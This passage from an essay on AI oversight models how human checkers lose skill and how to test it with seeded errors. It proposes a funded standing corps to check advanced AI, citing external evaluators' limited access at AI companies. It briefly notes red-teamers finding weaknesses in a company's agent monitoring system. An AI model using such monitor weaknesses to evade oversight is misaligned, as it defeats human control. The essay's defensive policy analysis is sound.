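After one period the organisation has qK left, after two periods q²K, and so on. The hardest moment is the last period before help arrives, which comes L − 1 periods after the failure. The skill left by then is q^(L−1) × K, and it must be at least K\*. Dividing both sides by q^(L−1) gives the rule:

K ≥ K\* / q^(L−1)

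Suppose the target requires a K of 1, people keep 90 per cent of their skill each period, and new training takes four periods to help. An organisation that starts with a K of 1 will fall to 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.729, so it misses its target from the second period onwards. It needs to start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.372. Its K then falls to 1.235, 1.111 and 1, just as the new training starts to help.

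The required reserve grows quickly as the lag gets longer. If checkers took ten years to train, as weapons designers did, and lost a tenth of their skill each year, the organisation would need about 2.6 times the minimum. If they lost a fifth each year, it would need almost 7.5 times the minimum.

The reserve of 1.372 applies to K, which measures how well people detect errors, not to the number of staff. To catch 90 per cent of errors without the checker, at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, a team needs a K of about 8.3. To stay at or above 90 per cent throughout those four periods, it must start with a K 1.372 times as high, or about 11.4, which corresponds to catching about 96 per cent of errors on the first day.

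A steady supply of trainees reduces the reserve an organisation needs. If people already in training add 0.1 to the organisation's skill each period, they replace the tenth that the others lose, so a starting stock of 1 is enough. The organisation can also hold a smaller reserve if reviewers keep their skill by checking work themselves during the outage, or if the outage is sure to end before new training could help. It may need no reserve if it can safely stop work until the checker is running again.

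### Testing with seeded errors

The rule is useful only if the organisation can measure K and q. Real errors may be too rare to use in a test, and nobody knows about the ones that every reviewer missed. Gan and Gan therefore suggest seeded errors, which are known mistakes that testers plant in work they have otherwise verified. To test a team that reviews software, a tester might remove the line that checks whether a user has permission to open a file.

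Reviewers would check a mix of seeded and clean cases they had not seen before, with the automated checker turned off. The testers would count the errors caught and the clean cases wrongly rejected, and calculate d′. Supervision matters because in Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 per cent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter did so in the next pilot despite stricter warnings.

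The test also has to be large. A reviewer who catches 50 errors in 100 seeded cases and wrongly rejects five of 100 clean ones has an estimated d′ of 1.645, with a standard error of about 0.25. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, her true detection rate could be anywhere from about 31 to about 69 per cent. Using 400 clean cases instead of 100 would reduce the standard error to 0.16.

To estimate q, testers would repeat the test after one or more periods with little practice or training. If K fell from 4 to 3.24 over two periods, q² would be 0.81 and q would be 0.9. But that fall is smaller than the error in a single 200-case test, so the organisation would have to combine results from many reviewers or wait longer between tests. A small team that tested itself once a year could easily miss a slow decline.

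Testers can score the automated checker on the same cases. In Gan and Gan's example with the middle checker, the people working alone have a squared d′ of 2.71 and the checker has 6.25, so together they should reach 8.96. A lower figure would mean that the people and the checker tend to detect the same things, or that people accept the checker's verdict when they should trust their own. Repeating the test on recent work can also reveal that the checker has become worse while still appearing to run normally.

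Seeded errors show only whether reviewers can find the kinds of mistake that testers thought to plant. If testers reuse the same few kinds, reviewers may learn to spot those and little else, as pilots learned the standard exercises in their tests. A good score is therefore much better evidence that reviewers can catch familiar errors than that they can catch new ones.

No existing study shows whether a better checker causes people's unaided skill to decline as the model predicts. Gan and Gan propose introducing a checking tool to different teams in random order, recording how much each team practises, and repeatedly testing the teams without the tool. They would also give some randomly chosen teams extra training to see whether it can replace the lost practice. If those teams kept their skill at little cost, organisations could use very good checkers without becoming so vulnerable when one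 failed.

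## Designing a standing corps to check advanced AI

Outsiders already check some of the most advanced AI systems, but they work in small teams and see only what the companies agree to show them. A standing corps would need more people and firmer rights of access. So far, access seems to have been harder to get than money.

### Who checks AI companies now

Britain has an AI Security Institute and the United States has a Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Taxpayers fund both, so neither needs money from AI companies, but both need the companies' cooperation. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* describes the company's agreements with both bodies as voluntary.

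METR is a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began giving METR's staff what Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls employee-like access. Six have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic does not pay METR for this, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). METR relies on donors, including the British institute, and has a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies, though they let it use their models for free.

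Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. It can make METR remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of how Anthropic builds its models (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified.

Anthropic had a broader right to redact METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covered anything not already public. METR was free to state its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. Readers therefore have to take much of the reasoning on trust, whereas users of the Latin dictionary get the passages along with the definition.

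In November OpenAI announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the four groups publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Transluce describes its own terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff get six weeks with a handful of models, and OpenAI approves each person and decides on any request to see more. They may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Their complete report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees the company but is not really an outsider.

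Apollo Research's six evaluators have four months for their pilot at OpenAI. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), they cannot publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it another way. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that the team would examine training, testing and internal use. By early December, Apollo's head of research had complained that OpenAI had reduced this to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called that a mischaracterisation, as Faisal reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026). Outside researchers cited in EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching any definite finding.

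| Checkers | Who pays them | Who grants access | Who can redact or delay reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government institutes | Taxpayers | Each company, voluntarily | Depends on the agreement |
| METR at Anthropic | Mostly donors | Anthropic | Anthropic can redact but not veto |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | METR and Transluce take no payment from OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI can redact and ask for delays |

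OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access, but many safety researchers think the company's new safety programme falls far short of that, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Anthropic gives METR more generous access and compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. But Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, while a bank cannot dismiss its examiners, as Gyges (2026) points out in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* A permanent corps would therefore need a legal right of entry.

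### What a proof checker cannot settle

Some of the corps's work would be mathematical. In October 2026 OpenAI released 719 mathematics manuscripts written by AI. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026) report in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* that about 42 per cent of the main results came with versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

When Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms and nobody has to reread the steps. Somebody still has to check whether the formal statement is the theorem the author announced. Suppose the theorem is about every odd number above 2, and an AI translating it into Lean writes "prime" instead of "odd". Lean may well accept a proof of that statement, and the result will be correct, but it will not cover 9, 15 or any other odd number that isn't prime.

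Eigner and colleagues describe mismatches that Bastounis and colleagues found between formal statements and the original text. One formal estimate used *m* + 5 derivatives where the text had *m* + 4. Lean also defines the greatest lower bound of an empty set of numbers as 0, so an undefined quantity can appear to have a value. Another project translated 26 textbooks into Lean, mostly with other AIs checking the meaning, and many of its formal statements were wrong.

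Bastounis and colleagues also proved that no program can always tell whether a translation is faithful. This gives only limited support for human checkers, because a program could still be right nearly every time, and people make mistakes too. A better argument is that some questions have no answer until a person chooses one, such as whether an author's "natural numbers" include 0. Ragimbold, the Cologne schoolmaster, thought "interior angle" meant an acute angle. A proof checker working from his definition would have rejected the theorem about triangles, and he could easily have concluded that it was false.

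A careful checker settles the list of claims before running any software, so that nobody can swap a hard claim for an easier one unnoticed. She then puts the formal statement back into ordinary language without seeing the translator's reasoning. She also removes one condition at a time and reruns the proof. If the proof still passes without a condition that the author called essential, the formal version never used that condition, and she has to find out why.

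All this takes mathematical training, but much less time than following a long proof. People could do it even for a theorem whose proof nobody understands, as long as they understood the definitions.

### Judging research that has no proof

Most AI safety research cannot be written as Lean proofs, so someone has to judge it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) asked AI models to choose between the two safety research proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for humans and 50 per cent for random guessing. With only 92 pairs, the model's true rate could be anywhere from about 50 to about 70 per cent. Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 and found that two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*).

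This is good evidence that people still have something to add, but it would be rash to base a permanent institution on one small test, which a later model may pass. The labels are also experts' opinions, so a high score means agreeing with experts, who may all make the same mistake.

An accuracy of 77 per cent is not very good, since it means disagreeing with the labels on almost one pair in four. Several judges can do better than one. If three people are each right 77 per cent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority will be right about 87 per cent of the time, rising to about 92 per cent with five people. But their mistakes become related if the senior person speaks first. Zong and Zhang (2026) therefore want reviewers to record a judgement before they see anyone else's, and would keep the first version even if the reviewer later revised it (*AI-Native Academia Should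 Build a Community Verification Layer*).

### Can human review make things worse?

Human checking can make results worse, which is a serious objection to a standing corps. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people and AI working together often did worse than the better of the two alone. Most of the experiments used older and simpler AI, so the size of the effect may be different now, but the effect itself is plausible.

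Suppose an AI system answers 950 questions out of 1,000 correctly. A reviewer corrects half of the 50 wrong answers, but she also rejects 5 per cent of the right answers, or about 48. If she replaces those with wrong answers, her review raises the number of errors from 50 to 73.

The reviewer in this example did useful work but had too much power. If she could send answers back for another look but not replace them, the 48 false alarms would take up time, but she would still flag the 25 mistakes she found. Members of the corps should therefore be able to question work, and in serious cases delay it, but not substitute their own answer.

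*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between finding an AI system's errors and working with the system so well that human and AI together do better than either alone. A corps needs only to find errors, which is less demanding. The paper also warns that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, where people are responsible for preventing harm but have no means of doing so.

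### Why not let other AIs do it?

AI checkers are cheap and don't get bored, but Catalini and colleagues warn that they may make the same mistakes as the system they are checking. If both misread a theorem in the same way, the checker will miss the error. Using checkers from different companies may help less than hoped because, as Eigner and colleagues note, even programs that people wrote independently tend to fail in related ways.

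The corps would still be foolish to refuse AI's help. A checker works about 220 days a year, so 500 checkers have 110,000 working days a year. If two people each spent ten days on every one of OpenAI's 719 manuscripts, that release would take 14,380 days, or 13 per cent of the total. If such releases came every month, the corps could not keep up even if it did nothing else. Machine-learning researchers already struggle with volume. NeurIPS, one of their main conferences, needed more than 20,000 reviewers for 21,575 papers in 2025, according to Zong and Zhang.

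AI is more useful when it reports a fault than when it finds none, because a reported fault gives people something specific to check. If an AI says a formal statement is missing a condition, a person can read the statement to see whether it is. A false report wastes a few hours but does not let bad work through. People should therefore examine the faults AIs report, along with a random sample of the work AIs have passed.

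The sample need not be large. If checkers examine 200 pieces of work and find no errors, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1.5 per cent of all the pieces are faulty, assuming they would notice every error. If they would notice only half, the limit rises to about 3 per cent. The corps therefore needs to know what share of errors its checkers catch before it can draw firm conclusions about the AI's work.

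A random sample is likely to miss a single disastrous error among thousands of harmless ones. Zong and Zhang propose a score for choosing what else to check. It multiplies how uncertain a claim is, how much depends on it, how neglected it has been, how well the reviewer's skills fit, how independent the reviewer is, and how much another check would add, then divides by the cost. They have not yet tested whether the score picks out the right work, but it might at least stop reviewers from all reading the same famous papers.

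### What 500 checkers would cost

As an illustration, suppose the corps has 500 qualified checkers who each serve for 25 years. Twenty will leave in a typical year, so twenty newcomers must start training each year to replace them. If training takes six years, there will be 120 trainees at any time. At an assumed $300,000 a year per person for pay, offices and equipment, the full corps of 620 would cost $186 million a year.

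The 25-year career is the most doubtful assumption, because AI companies would try to hire the checkers. If they stayed only ten years, the corps would need 50 newcomers a year and 300 trainees, and the cost would rise to $240 million. Matching the companies' salaries could cost far more. The figures also leave out computing, which could be expensive.

In the six months to August 2026, METR secured commitments of about $71 million, according to its *Updates*. That would fund the imagined corps for less than five months, but it is a large sum for an organisation whose website names about 25 technical staff besides its leaders. In late 2025, METR was seeking about $5 million for each of its main lines of work, enough for about 16 people at $300,000 each (METR, 2025).

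Governments already spend comparable sums on rare expertise, so they could afford the corps too. The German academies' programme, whose work includes dictionaries, costs about half as much as the corps would. The American nuclear weapons agency's budget for research, testing and engineering is more than seventeen times the corps' cost.

Who pays matters more than the amount. Donors might lose interest, and legislators can cut a budget in any year. A levy on AI companies would grow with the industry, but the companies would lobby for exemptions, as Japanese landowners did when they owed rice to Ise. An endowment would be steadier. It would need $4.65 billion to provide $186 million a year at a 4 per cent spending rate. Anthropic alone could be worth more than $2 trillion when it goes public, according to IT之家, and a quarter of one per cent of that would be enough. Companies would have less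 influence over the corps if they made a single irrevocable gift than if they paid a fee every year.

### Six years of training for a subject that keeps changing

If a government waited to recruit people until it distrusted its AI checkers, the recruits would be no use for six years, so the corps must already have enough skill in reserve. But AI changes a great deal in six years. If the corps replaces a fifth of its syllabus every year, only about a quarter of the syllabus a trainee started with will remain when she qualifies.

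Trainees should therefore begin with subjects that change slowly, such as statistics, proof, programming and the design of experiments, and study particular AI systems near the end. Qualified checkers would have to keep learning too. Some of them should always be working on the newest systems and revising the course based on what they find.

Training one person costs $1.8 million at these prices. An AI company could hire the new checker the next day without having paid for any of the training, just as rival masters poached apprentices. The corps could withhold part of its checkers' pay until they had served for some years, but it should also accept that many will leave. Most contributors to the Latin dictionary stayed for only about two years, but the universities that later employed them keep them reading Latin. Former checkers who went to universities could return in an emergency, but those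 who joined AI companies and owned shares in them could not return to check their employer.

### Practising without AI, and finding out who was right

People who check AI with AI all day may lose some of their ability to do without it. One day a week without AI seems a reasonable start, although nobody knows how much is enough. Checkers should do real work on those days, because people can get good at exercises without getting better at the job. They might reread formal statements that an AI had already approved, or look for ways round a company's safeguards. A METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks looking for ways round the system that OpenAI uses to watch its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses, according to METR.

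Checkers can find out whether their predictions were right, which nuclear weapons designers no longer can. Before a company tests a new model, each checker could write down what she expects it to do, then compare her prediction with the result. She could do this dozens of times a year, whereas weapons designers waited months or years for each explosion when weapons were still tested. The corps could also use these records to decide whose judgement to trust, instead of relying on reputation as the schoolmasters of Liège and Cologne did.

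Deliberately planting errors in the work that checkers review would test the rest of their job. Outsiders who want to embarrass the corps should plant them, because the checkers' own teachers would tend to choose the kinds of mistake they had taught.

### Two rival bodies

A rival body could supply those outsiders. A corps of 500 could be split into two of 250, and each would plant errors for the other to find and repeat some of the other's checks. They should use different methods and different AI tools, since two teams running the same software would share its mistakes. They also need different funders, preferably in different countries, so that no single government could close both.

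Splitting the corps into two bodies would leave each with few people per subject. If each body divided its people among ten subjects, it would have 25 checkers and only one newcomer a year in each subject. One resignation could leave a gap that took six years to fill. The two bodies could train their recruits together in statistics and programming, then separate them before they learn to judge AI systems.

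Having two bodies would also give thieves two places from which to steal the companies' secrets. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but companies will reasonably ask for strong protection before they open their systems to hundreds of outsiders. The risk of theft may be their best argument against a legal right of entry, and the corps would have to spend a substantial amount of money to reduce it.

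### Making findings count

METR has had some success with only the right to publish. In May, METR (2026) found that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. But METR disagreed with Anthropic in its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. It could publish that view but could not make Anthropic act on it.

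A corps should be able to demand a written answer to its findings by a fixed date and, for the most serious ones, delay a release while a government decides what to do. Its full reports should go to officials cleared to read them, even when the public gets a shorter version. It should not decide whether a risk is worth taking. The directors of the weapons laboratories don't decide whether to resume nuclear testing either, but they have to tell the president every year whether they think the country needs a test.

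Two bodies need a rule on whether one objection is enough to delay a release. Suppose each body catches 90 per cent of dangerous releases and wrongly objects to 5 per cent of safe ones, and their mistakes are unrelated. If either can cause a delay, they will stop 99 per cent of the dangerous releases but also nearly 10 per cent of the safe ones. If both must object, they will stop only 81 per cent of the dangerous releases and almost none of the safe ones. One objection could reasonably be enough for a delay of a few weeks, while a longer delay could require both.

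### When the work gets too hard for people

The most serious objection is that AI may soon produce work that no human can judge, however well trained. Catalini and colleagues call work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify the "Runaway Risk Zone", and expect it to grow. Margondai and colleagues say that people still have an advantage in some areas, such as very long tasks and new kinds of problems, but that this advantage has been shrinking.

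They may well be right, and training cannot solve the problem indefinitely. But the corps could at least find the limit of what its checkers can catch. Testers could plant errors that are progressively harder to find and record the level of difficulty at which checkers do no better than guessing. If that level moved closer to the difficulty of ordinary work from one year to the next, the government would have some warning.

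Beyond that point, checkers should report that they cannot tell. Eigner and colleagues count "undecided" as a legitimate verdict. Officials might use the AI's work anyway, but they would know no human had checked it. A corps that kept approving work it could not judge would be worse than no corps, because people would believe somebody was in control.

### Keeping the corps honest and open

Anyone who checks an industry for 25 years gets to know the people in it. Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. A company can also try to acquire its checkers. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered acquiring Goodfire for more than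 $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

AI companies could not buy a public corps, but they could offer its members jobs. The corps could forbid members to own shares in AI companies and make them wait a year or two before joining a company they had checked. It should still accept people who used to work for those companies, because few others know how the systems are made, but it could keep them from checking their former employers' work for a few years.

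The opposite danger is that the corps becomes closed to outsiders, like the guilds that favoured masters' sons. A test with seeded errors helps because examiners can mark it without knowing who taught the candidate. The corps could also reserve five of its twenty places each year for mid-career people who learned the work elsewhere. They would need less training and be more likely to notice when a habit of the corps no longer made sense.
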